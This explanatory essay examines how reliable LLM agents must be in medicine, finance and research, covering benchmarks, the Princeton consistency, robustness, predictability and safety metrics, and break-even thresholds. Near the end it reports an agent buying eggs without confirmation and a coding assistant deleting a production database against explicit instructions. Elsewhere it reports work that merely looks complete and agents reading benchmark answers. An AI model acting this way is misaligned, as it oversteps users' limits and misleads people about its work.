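# How reliable LLM agents must be for medicine, finance and scientific research

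## What agents do in medicine, finance and science, and what their errors cost

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), such as Claude or GPT, to carry out tasks, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions about them. An LLM takes in text and produces text, and on its own it cannot look anything up or send anything. An agent gives the model tools, which are other programs it can call, such as a database search, a calculator or a form that places an order. It runs the model in a loop, feeding each tool's result back into the model before the next step.

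*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the text the model receives, runs the tools the model's output calls for, and keeps track of what has happened so far. The agent repeats three steps in a loop, plan, act and observe, until the task is done. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), does not count a system without that loop as an agent. The report uses "plan" as shorthand for producing the sort of text a person would write when planning, which does not imply understanding or intent. Chess engines and self-driving cars run in loops too, but "agent" here always means a system that contains a language model.

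### One task, from request to action

Renewing a prescription is a convenient example because the task is short and software already does it. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Utah had begun letting a system from the start-up Doctronic approve some renewals without a doctor's signature. Suppose a patient takes lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, and has a week of tablets left. The patient opens a web page, asks for a renewal and photographs the label on the last bottle. Requests in Utah start the same way, according to Drug Topics (2026), but the rest of the example is invented and simplified.

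The harness passes the model its instructions, the request, the photograph and a list of tools. The model first outputs a short structured command to run one of the tools, such as a check that the patient's identity matches the name on the label. The harness runs the check and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model's next output is a question to the patient about any new medicines since the last prescription. The patient types "spironolactone", and the model then outputs a command to search a database of drug interactions. The database returns a warning because spironolactone and the drug being renewed both raise potassium in the blood, and too much potassium can disturb the rhythm of the heart. The agent can finish by sending the renewal to the pharmacy or by passing the case to a clinician, a step known as escalation, and in this case it should escalate.

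A web form with fixed rules could do much of this. The agent's loop lets it adapt to answers that nobody listed in advance, but also adds ways to go wrong. The model may misread 10 milligrams as 40, skip the question about new medicines, or renew the prescription despite the warning. It may also refuse a patient who needs the tablets.

In finance, take an analyst who wants to know what a company's shareholders would receive if it became a real estate investment trust, a type of company that holds property and pays out most of its taxable income. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe a task much like this one from APEX-Agents, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for banking, consulting and law. The agent gets a folder with the company's documents and a spreadsheet, mixed in with files about unrelated companies. It must find the right documents,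 extract the figures, forecast the yearly payments $D_t$ and convert them to today's value at a discount rate $r$:

$$PV = \sum_t \frac{D_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

If the agent uses the $50 million a year from an old filing instead of the $40 million in the current one, every term and the total will be 25% too large, but the spreadsheet will look just as tidy.

In science, a researcher gives the agent a dataset and a hypothesis, such as that people who sleep less have higher blood pressure. The agent opens the files, works out what the columns mean, removes or repairs bad rows, picks a statistical test, writes and runs the code, and reports the result. Many errors can arise in the routine work of preparing the data. Suppose a file has 1,000 rows and a true average reading of 130, but ten readings are missing and were entered as 999. If the agent overlooks this, the code still runs without an error message,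 but the average comes out at about 139. If the missing readings are mostly from people who sleep less, the agent may also report false support for the hypothesis.

### Three degrees of autonomy

How far the effects of such an error spread depends on what the agent may do with its result. Reid and colleagues call this autonomy, the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently, and note that a harness can include approval checkpoints, where the loop stops until a person agrees. An agent *advises* if it hands over a result and leaves all action to a person. It *acts after approval* if it prepares an action that a person must approve. It *acts alone* if nobody reviews the individual case first.

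| Task | Advises | Acts after approval | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a prescription | Lists interactions and suggests a renewal or a visit | Drafts the prescription for a doctor to sign | Sends it to the pharmacy |
| Answering from company filings | Gives the analyst a figure and the pages behind it | Prepares a client report or a trade for the analyst to release | Sends the report or places the trade |
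| Testing a hypothesis | Proposes a test and the code for it | Runs the analysis once the researcher has agreed to the plan | Runs it and starts the next experiment on the strength of the result |

The same model can serve in any of these columns. Whoever deploys the agent chooses how much autonomy it has, so its autonomy is not a measure of its ability. Deployments also mix the columns. For example, a renewal agent may handle easy cases alone and escalate the rest, so its safety depends on how reliably it separates easy cases from hard ones.

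### What makes an error costly

Some errors can be reversed. A pharmacist can cancel a mistaken renewal until the patient collects the tablets, but nobody can undo a cardiac arrest that the tablets cause. A bank can correct a report before the client reads it. Once the client has traded on it, reversing the trade means accepting the current market price, though money can compensate for the loss. In science, a journal can correct the record with a single notice, but this doesn't restore the two years another laboratory may have spent building on the result.

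How long an error goes unnoticed varies as much within a field as between fields. A dangerous drug interaction may put a patient in hospital within days, but a drug that is no longer the best choice can go unquestioned for much longer. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which wanted the state's pilot suspended, warned that people who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The same risk arises when a hurried doctor signs every renewal request. In finance, a trade for ten times the intended number of shares should show up when the firm reconciles its books, while an inflated valuation can go undetected for years and the resulting loss can then be mistaken for bad luck. In science, nobody has to check a data analysis by a set date, so a faulty one may never be corrected unless someone repeats the work.

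When errors take a long time to discover, they probably do harm for longer, and agents are probably also more likely to make them. Reid and colleagues attribute agents' strength in software engineering to the fact that a program can check the output and errors surface quickly, which gives developers a good signal for training models. They find agents weakest where no quick check exists, such as in law and long-range planning. Much of medicine and a fair amount of science seem to belong in the same category.

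Agents' errors harm different people in each field. In medicine, the harm falls on the patient, who usually had no say in the software's design and no way to check it. In finance, clients, investors or the firm itself lose money. A firm that trades its own money saves on labour by using an agent but also bears the losses, which gives it a reason to be careful. A vendor of medical software has that reason only because of lawsuits, regulators and its reputation. The harm from a false scientific finding spreads across other researchers, funders and, in medical research, patients who may fall ill years later.

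The biggest difference between agents and the people whose work they take over is how widely an agent can repeat the same mistake. Ten thousand runs of one agent share a model, a harness and a set of instructions, so they can all go wrong in the same way, whereas two tired doctors tend to make different mistakes. If an agent handles 10,000 renewals, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error, the expected number of errors is 10, whether or not the errors share a cause. If the errors are independent, the actual number will nearly always be between 3 and 20. If they all stem from one fault that is either present or absent, there is a 99.9% chance of no errors and a 0.1% chance of 10,000. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. In finance, a shared fault could lead many funds to misread the same footnote and trade the same way on it. In science, agents at ten laboratories could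 all mishandle missing values in the same way, and the agreement between the ten resulting papers would look like confirmation. However, once a shared fault is found, one repair fixes it for every run, which isn't possible with mistakes made by thousands of different doctors.

### What agents can do as of December 2026

The best agents can do difficult scientific and engineering work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in tests before their release on November 9, the models settled two open questions about black holes, produced complete, working designs for three electronic devices, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Fable 5.2 can work for days on loosely specified engineering problems and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. It scores 74.6% on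 Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The best score in that table on a benchmark of business workflows is 53.9%, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

In finance, the top score on APEX-Agents was 30% in February 2026. Brand and Burnham attribute it to Claude Opus 4.6, which several stronger models have since overtaken. In medicine, there is less evidence from actual practice. Ardic (2026) reviewed clinical agents in November and found mostly technical validation studies, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, with relatively few studies that followed agents in routine care.

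*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 paid freelance projects that professionals had already completed, including product designs, architectural drawings, videos, data analyses and web games. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200; the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. An agent gets the brief and the input files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easier when nearly all the work fails, as it did here, and the researchers expected agreement to decline as the agents' work grew more complex.

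In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects and would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Evaluators marked 45.6% of all deliverables as poor in quality, 35.7% as incomplete and 17.6% as containing corrupted files. Failures included an 8-second video where the client had ordered 8 minutes.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives the best score by mid-2026 as 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise came from giving agents more time and better software. Brand and Burnham note that the first runs had a one-hour limit and little useful software installed, while by mid-2026 an agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and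 better software than in the first runs and scored only about 4%, so better models must account for much of the gain.

The strongest agent on the list, with a success rate of 41.3%, still falls short on almost three projects in five, and it is hard to predict which ones. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not drop as projects took people longer. Agents finished some work in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at some that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. A doctor can renew a prescription very quickly, but that is weak evidence that an agent will get it right.

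Failed work can look successful. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was untextured and malformed, which only someone who opened the model would know. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators.

The index leans heavily towards visual and multimedia work, because evaluators had to judge the output by looking or listening, and it leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client. Its percentages do not carry over to prescriptions or valuations, but a single model will probably do some of that work brilliantly and fail at the rest, since this happens in office work too. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% on average in October on the regular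 tasks of the research institute Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. A month later, none of the six models tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), including the two in the title, met the institute's standard for an employee.

A client can send back a bad ring design, and the index's evaluators could compare it with a professional's version. The patient on lisinopril can neither send back a bad renewal nor compare it with a professional's. An agent that got 41% of renewals right would be useless. One that got 99% right could help or harm patients, depending on what happens to the hundredth patient, what service that patient would have had otherwise, and whether the failures are consistent and predictable, which an average does not reveal. How reliable must an agent be before using it is better than the alternative?

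The agent caught that patient's drug interaction only because the patient remembered the name of a new drug and typed it in. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should go ahead only if the agent can access the patient's existing health record. A record does not depend on anyone's memory, but it can be out of date, and an agent can misread even the right page. How much more can we trust an agent that has the right records, documents and data?

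## Reliability as distinct from average accuracy

Take two agents that each complete 80% of their tasks correctly. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 80% and always fails on the rest. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, every time. A benchmark that runs each task once gives them the same score. A measure called pass^k separates them. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over the $T$ tasks in a test:

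$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

Here $p_t$ is the agent's chance of success on task $t$. For $k=8$, the steady agent scores 80%, because it succeeds all eight times on any task it can do once. The erratic agent scores $0.8^8$, or about 17%.

Suppose two agents each get 80% of prescription renewals right, and each patient needs eight renewals in a row. The steady agent gets all eight right for four patients in five and all eight wrong for the fifth. The erratic agent makes mistakes at random, so it gets at least one renewal wrong for 83% of patients. A clinic can work around the steady agent's failures if the patients affected have something in common that people can see beforehand. If they all have kidney disease, for example, the clinic can send every patient with kidney disease to a doctor and leave the others to the agent. If the failures have no pattern, knowing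 that the agent fails consistently for the same patients is little help with a patient it has never handled. With the erratic agent, a doctor would have to check every renewal to find the one in five that is wrong.

Erratic agents have the advantage that repeated runs can correct their failures. If the clinic runs the erratic agent five times on each request and takes the majority result, the success rate rises from 80% to 94%, provided that errors in the runs are independent and nothing goes to the pharmacy before the vote. Repetition does not correct the steady agent's failures. Consistency is not good in itself, since an agent that overlooks the same drug interaction every time is perfectly consistent, and its error reaches every patient who takes that pair of drugs.

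### Four dimensions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to measure what average accuracy leaves out. The Princeton University group looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control judge their systems, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way when run again under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can detect when it is likely to fail. Safety, in a deliberately narrow sense, is how bad the consequences are when it fails.

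Engineers have a stricter definition of reliability: the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues do not use it because it requires an agreed idea of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, and a general-purpose agent has none of these. Their reasoning seems right for an assistant that may meet any web page or request, but less obviously so for a service that only renews prescriptions, where the mix of requests is fairly stable and a pharmacist could write down what counts as a failure.

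Each dimension has its own formulas, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. For **consistency**, the main one compares the outcomes of repeated runs. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$, the score for that task is

$$C_t = (2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

and outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Two further measures compare the actions an agent takes from run to run: whether it uses the same types of action in the same proportions, and whether it takes them in the same order. Another measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary. A bank that has to audit an agent's steps will care about the order of actions even when the final figure is right. A researcher who wants many different hypotheses may prefer an agent that scores badly here, and Rabanser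 and colleagues allow users to drop the measures that don't suit them.

**Robustness** is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. It has three versions, which cover faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Even an agent with low accuracy scores 1 if the altered conditions don't lower its accuracy further.

**Predictability** depends on the confidence $c_i$, between 0 and 1, that an agent attaches to result $i$, and on the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. Calibration is the match between confidence and the rate of success. To compute it, one sorts the $N$ results into $B$ bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence $\bar c_b$ and the share correct $\bar y_b$, and weights each gap by the number of results $n_b$ in the bin. The sum is the calibration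 error, and the score is 1 minus the error:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\bar y_b - \bar c_b\rvert$$

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct results from wrong ones. Pair every correct result with every wrong one, and count the share of pairs in which the correct result has the higher confidence:

$$P_{\text{AUROC}} = \frac{\#\{(i,j): y_i=1,\; y_j=0,\; c_i>c_j\}}{n_{\text{correct}}\cdot n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

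Guessing scores 0.5 if each tie counts as half a pair. Rabanser and colleagues describe their formula as equivalent to the standard measure, which counts ties this way, but the formula as printed gives ties no credit. The difference could matter because agents often repeat the same round number, which creates ties.

The Brier score takes the squared distance between confidence and outcome, averages it over all results and subtracts it from 1, so that it rewards calibration and discrimination together:

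$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Two hypothetical agents each get 70 of 100 cases right. The first gives every answer 70% confidence. On scales where 1 is best, its calibration is 1, its discrimination is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.79. The second gives 90% confidence to its right answers and 20% to its wrong ones. Its calibration is only 0.87, because those confidences should have been 100% and 0%, but its discrimination is 1 and its Brier score is 0.98. A hospital could use the first agent's confidence to estimate how many answers are wrong, but not which ones. It would much rather have the second agent, despite the worse calibration, because it could act on the confident answers and escalate the others.

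**Safety** starts from a list of rules, such as checking a customer's identity before opening the account. Another language model, GPT-4o, reads the log of each run and looks for violations. For each task with a violation, the worst one counts, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The score is

$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation})\times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

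or 1 minus the chance of a violation times the average severity when one occurs.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability (measured only by the Brier score) and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because severe violations are rare, and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves well on 99 tasks and wipes a database on the hundredth has a safety score of 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat any worsening of safety as a separate constraint that good results elsewhere cannot offset. But the safety score has the same weakness because it is also an average. One high-severity violation in 100 tasks gives 0.99, and so do four low-severity ones. Anyone choosing an agent for a hospital or a trading desk therefore needs the number of violations at each level of severity.

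### A formula that counted unanimous tasks

The version of the paper that the group released in February 2026 had a different formula for outcome consistency, and it didn't work. It took the variance of a task's results, divided it by the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1. Results here are only ever 0 or 1. With a success rate $\hat p$ over $K$ runs, the usual estimate of variance from a sample is

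$$s^2 = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

and the largest variance possible at that success rate is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. The success rate cancels. The ratio is $K/(K-1)$ for every task with mixed results, whether the agent succeeded once in five runs or four times. With five runs the score comes to $1-1.25=-0.25$, which the code rounded up to 0. A unanimous task scored 1, so the average was simply the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

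Princeton HAL's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page, which predates the correction, shows the effect. It lists an outcome consistency of 0.423 for that model on a test of 26 tasks, exactly what 11 unanimous tasks would produce.

Four readers spotted the mistake, and the version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, uses the formula $(2\hat p-1)^2$. Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, attributes the error to the choice of variance estimate. (HAL is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the group's system for testing agents.) But changing the estimate alone would not have fixed the error, because without the factor $K/(K-1)$ the ratio is exactly 1 and every mixed task still scores 0. The published formula fixes this by dividing by 0.25, the largest variance that results of 0 and 1 can have at any success rate.

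| Successes in five runs | February score | ICML score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The new formula has two side effects. First, five runs per task make agents look more consistent than they are, because success rates over so few runs vary by chance. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts at every task should score 0 but will average 0.2, and the erratic agent from the start of this section should score 0.36 but will average 0.49. Second, consistency now depends on accuracy, which the February formula was meant to cancel out, though it cancelled out everything else as well. Given enough runs, an agent that is right 95% of the time cannot score below 0.81, however its failures are spread across tasks, whereas one that is right half the time can score anything from 0 to 1.

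### The experiment

The February version covered 14 models released over 18 months, according to the researchers' announcement, Normal Tech's *New Paper*. The ICML version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers ran them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning, each with a short factual answer. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings, and makes changes or issues refunds under the airline's policies. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

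Those errors had distorted predictability as well as accuracy, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Princeton HAL's *Provider* page for Google's models lists Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy as 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the verified ones, and its predictability as 0.56 and 0.78 respectively.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and dropped words. They changed date formats and field names in the data the tools returned, and made tool calls fail at random, for example with timeouts or server errors. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100.

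Outcome consistency was low throughout. Agents that could solve a task often failed at it on another run. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, and on GAIA the cost of a run varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs can differ more.

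Most agents handled faulty tools and altered formats almost perfectly. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run a completely different search. This is worrying for any service where patients or clients type requests in their own words.

Calibration improved clearly in newer models, most of all in Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. If an agent's confidence is informative, its accuracy should rise when it is allowed to skip the tasks it is least sure of. Most agents' accuracy rose modestly this way on GAIA, but on τ-bench only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better than skipping tasks at random. With most of these models, an airline that told its agent to escalate whenever its confidence was low would therefore have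 escalated more or less arbitrary cases.

Newer models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation for every model was getting an amount of money wrong, by refunding more than the customer had paid, giving a credit of the wrong value or charging the wrong amount. This error persisted in models that had largely stopped breaking other rules. The sums were small and the airline was simulated, but taking a figure from the wrong filing is the same kind of mistake.

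### Scores for the models of 2026

The dashboard's newest entries are from the first half of 2026. The table compares three of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025. It uses the Google page and Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
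| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
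| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Princeton HAL concludes that, as the paper found, accuracy rises sharply with each new model while reliability improves slowly. On GAIA, it found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The highest overall score of any agent across both benchmarks is 0.87.

The dashboard includes no models released after May 2026, so it does not cover Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than earlier models at freelance projects. The claim that reliability lags is therefore based on models that are at least half a year old.

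### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

Comparing gains in accuracy and reliability can mislead because the two scores use different scales. The least accurate agent on the dashboard completes 16.7% of its tasks and has an overall reliability of 0.69, while the most reliable completes 74.6% and scores 0.87. Accuracy is 58 points higher and reliability 18 points higher, but the gap is much smaller when measured by how far each score falls short of perfect. By that measure, the second agent's error rate is 70% lower and its unreliability 58% lower. More accurate agents also tend to be more reliable. The six agents with the highest overall reliability are the six most accurate, and the rank correlation over all 15 is about 0.88.

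The lag in reliability holds up better under this change of scale in comparisons between successive models from one company. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, errors on GAIA fell by half, while the shortfall in reliability fell by less than a fifth. On τ-bench, errors fell by 37% and the shortfall by about a quarter.

Robustness makes up a third of the overall score but has little room to improve, since 12 of the 15 agents already score 0.92 or more on it. The fault test may be too easy. Rabanser and colleagues made 20% of tool calls fail, but in the procedure they describe, the software around the tool then tries up to three times to recover, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If their code works as printed, the agent sees a fault in only about $0.2\times0.7\times0.5\times0.3$, or 2%, of its calls. They acknowledge that scores are near the ceiling and call for harsher tests, such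 as tools whose interfaces change between versions.

Predictability has the opposite problem, because it rises whenever accuracy does. An agent with no insight into individual tasks could give its average success rate $a$ as its confidence in every answer, and its Brier score would be $1-a(1-a)$. Such an agent would score 0.75 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on GAIA and 0.82 with Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The models actually scored 0.71 and 0.78, so both did worse than the agent without insight, and greater accuracy alone would account for the whole improvement of 0.07. The same holds on τ-bench. GPT-5.5 does slightly better than the agent without insight on GAIA, with 0.80 against 0.77, and about the same on τ-bench. On this evidence the paper understates its case about predictability, because Google's models seem to have become almost no better at identifying which of their answers are wrong.

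That finding rests on agents rating their own confidence. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-ratings because they need no access to a model's internals, no training data and no second model. A separate model could instead judge the work, or a developer could read signals from inside the agent's own model. A hospital with time and money could also run an agent several times and treat disagreement between the runs as a warning, which may work better than asking the agent how confident it is. The scores show that an agent's self-ratings are of little use, but a well-built service need not depend on them.

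GPT-5.5 averages 0.72 for consistency across the two benchmarks, the same as the agent that fails five tasks in six. Much of that agent's score comes from failing the same tasks every time, which isn't true of GPT-5.5. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 is also less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model 13 months older. The test set-up may put newer models at a disadvantage. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, to zero wherever they could. The six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, do not offer that setting and ran at their defaults, so some of their variation may come from the extra randomness. Still, reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, and people also run them at those defaults in practice.

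These results come from two benchmarks, with one harness each. With 26 tasks, the margin of error on accuracy is about 8 percentage points either way, so the τ-bench scores of the three newest models in the table are indistinguishable. The harness can also change the results. The group's own harness for GAIA left the answers where an agent could read them, and some agents visited websites that host copies of the answers. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version. In December 2025, about a week after the group published its own results for Claude Opus 4.5, Kapoor declared that the same model, running in Anthropic's coding harness, had solved a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, according to Princeton HAL's *Insights* page. An agent's reliability depends on both the model and the harness, so a hospital that builds a better harness may get a more reliable agent from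 the same model.

A deeper objection is that reliability is only another name for capability. An agent that is always right is also consistent, can truthfully claim full confidence and never fails badly, so developers who raise accuracy far enough will also make agents reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument in the limit but reply that current agents are far from that point. The bounds on pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all $k$ attempts at a task, show how close an agent would have to be. If its average accuracy is $a$, pass^k lies between $a^k$, when the agent is equally likely to fail at every task, and $a$, when it always fails the same tasks. For eight attempts, the range is 17% to 80% at 80% accuracy, 92% to 99% at 99%, and 99.2% to 99.9% at 99.9%. The objection is therefore right about consistency, which matters less as accuracy rises.

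Average accuracy does not measure how severe an agent's mistakes are or whether its confidence distinguishes them from correct answers. Two agents that each renew 99% of prescriptions correctly can differ in the remaining 1%. One may send tablets to the wrong branch of a pharmacy, while the other may send a dangerous dose. They may also differ in whether they report lower confidence when they are wrong, which would let a doctor see the mistake in time. Raising both agents to 99.9% makes the failures rarer without making them milder or easier to spot.

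## How much reliability a task requires

To find the lowest success rate at which an agent is worth using, suppose that a correct action brings a benefit $B$, a wrong one does harm $H$, and not acting costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability $p$, the average value of letting it act is $pB-(1-p)H$. That is above zero only if

$$p>\frac{H}{B+H}$$

In the simplest case, this threshold is the reliability the task requires. If a wrong renewal does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good ($H=9B$), the agent must be right more than 90% of the time. If it does 99 times as much harm ($H=99B$), the threshold is 99%. Over 1,000 renewals, an agent with a 95% success rate gets 950 right and 50 wrong, which is a net gain of $500B$ if $H=9B$ and a net loss of $4{,}000B$ if $H=99B$. Raising the success rate to 98% would remove three-fifths of the mistakes, but with $H=99B$ it would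 still leave a net loss of $1{,}000B$, so the clinic would do better not to use the agent.

The threshold can also be very low. Suppose a researcher needs a few minutes to discard a bad hypothesis, and a good one is worth four times as much as those minutes. Then $H=B/4$, and the agent is worth running if more than one suggestion in five is good. An agent that only advises can therefore often be useful with a modest success rate, if the person reading its advice can quickly recognise a bad answer.

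### What the agent replaces

A patient whom the agent turns away can usually ask a doctor, so the agent has to do better than the doctor. Let $V_0$ be the average value per patient of the existing service, or baseline. If a doctor is right with probability $q$ and each of the doctor's mistakes does harm $H_0$, then $V_0=qB-(1-q)H_0$. The agent is better if

$$p>\frac{H+V_0}{B+H}$$

When the agent's and the doctor's mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is $q$, so the agent only has to be right more often than the doctor. Otherwise the threshold can be above or below $q$. In the table, a doctor's mistake always does $9B$ of harm.

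| What the agent replaces | Harm of an agent's mistake | $V_0$ | Required success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service at all | $9B$ | 0 | 90% |
| A doctor who is right 98% of the time | $9B$ | $0.8B$ | 98% |
| The same doctor, but one patient in four never gets an appointment | $9B$ | $0.6B$ | 96% |
| A doctor who is right 98% of the time | $18B$ | $0.8B$ | 98.9% |
| A doctor who is right 98% of the time | $4.5B$ | $0.8B$ | 96.4% |

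Saving money or a doctor's time also lowers the threshold. With $H=9B$, each saving worth $0.1B$ per patient lowers it by one percentage point.

An agent has to beat the best available alternative, which is sometimes doing nothing rather than using the existing service. When $H=9B$, a doctor who is right 85% of the time does more harm than good, because $V_0=-0.5B$. An agent with an 87% success rate would beat that doctor, but patients would be better off with neither.

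The threshold applies only to the cases the agent decides. Suppose an agent is right in 99% of the easier four-fifths of its cases and 79% of the rest, which is 95% overall. If the required rate is 98%, a clinic could not let the agent decide every case, but it could let the agent decide the easier four-fifths and send the rest to a doctor. Since the agent's confidence often fails to separate the two groups, the clinic would do better to sort cases by a fixed rule based on the patient's age, drugs and diagnoses.

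### How often people get it wrong

The doctor with a 98% success rate is hypothetical, and real error rates depend heavily on what counts as a mistake. *The prevalence and nature of prescribing and monitoring errors in English general practice* (Avery et al., 2013) reviewed 6,048 prescribed items for 1,777 patients and found an error in about one item in 20 and a severe error in one in 550. At those rates, 10,000 items would contain about 500 errors, about 18 of them severe. Most errors were mild or moderate, and the count includes incomplete instructions and missed blood tests as well as wrong doses. An agent that made a mistake in 3% of renewals might therefore be better than these doctors or much worse, depending on how many of its mistakes were severe.

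For finance, *Impact of errors in operational spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009) reports errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of the formula cells in 50 spreadsheets used by organisations. At those rates, a valuation with 200 formulas would contain two or three errors on average. Many of the errors had no effect on any figure, but some substantially changed important results. The error rate per cell is therefore a poor baseline for an agent score that counts whole tasks, such as the 30% on APEX-Agents. For a fair comparison, a bank needs to know how often its analysts' final valuations are wrong by more than a stated amount.

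Both measurements predate LLM agents, so they describe people working without them. If doctors now use software that catches some of their errors, an agent working alone has to beat a doctor who uses that software, and the baseline will rise as the software improves.

### A separate target for each kind of failure

Harm varies far more between failures than a single $H$ suggests, and a success rate counts every failure equally. Rabanser and colleagues cite two incidents from 2025. OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought some for $31.43 without the user's confirmation. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions not to touch it.

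To allow for this, give each kind of failure $k$ its own rate $r_k$ and harm $H_k$. Acting is then better than not acting if

$$pB>\sum_k r_kH_k$$

Suppose a correct renewal is worth $B$ to the patient, sending tablets to the wrong pharmacy does harm of $B$, and a dangerous dose does harm of $10{,}000B$. Of the two agents that each get 99% of renewals right, the one that fails only by choosing the wrong pharmacy is worth $0.98B$ per renewal on average. If one in ten of the other agent's failures is a dangerous dose, that agent is worth about $-9B$ per renewal, which is much worse than doing nothing. To break even, it would have to send fewer than about one dangerous dose in 10,000 renewals.

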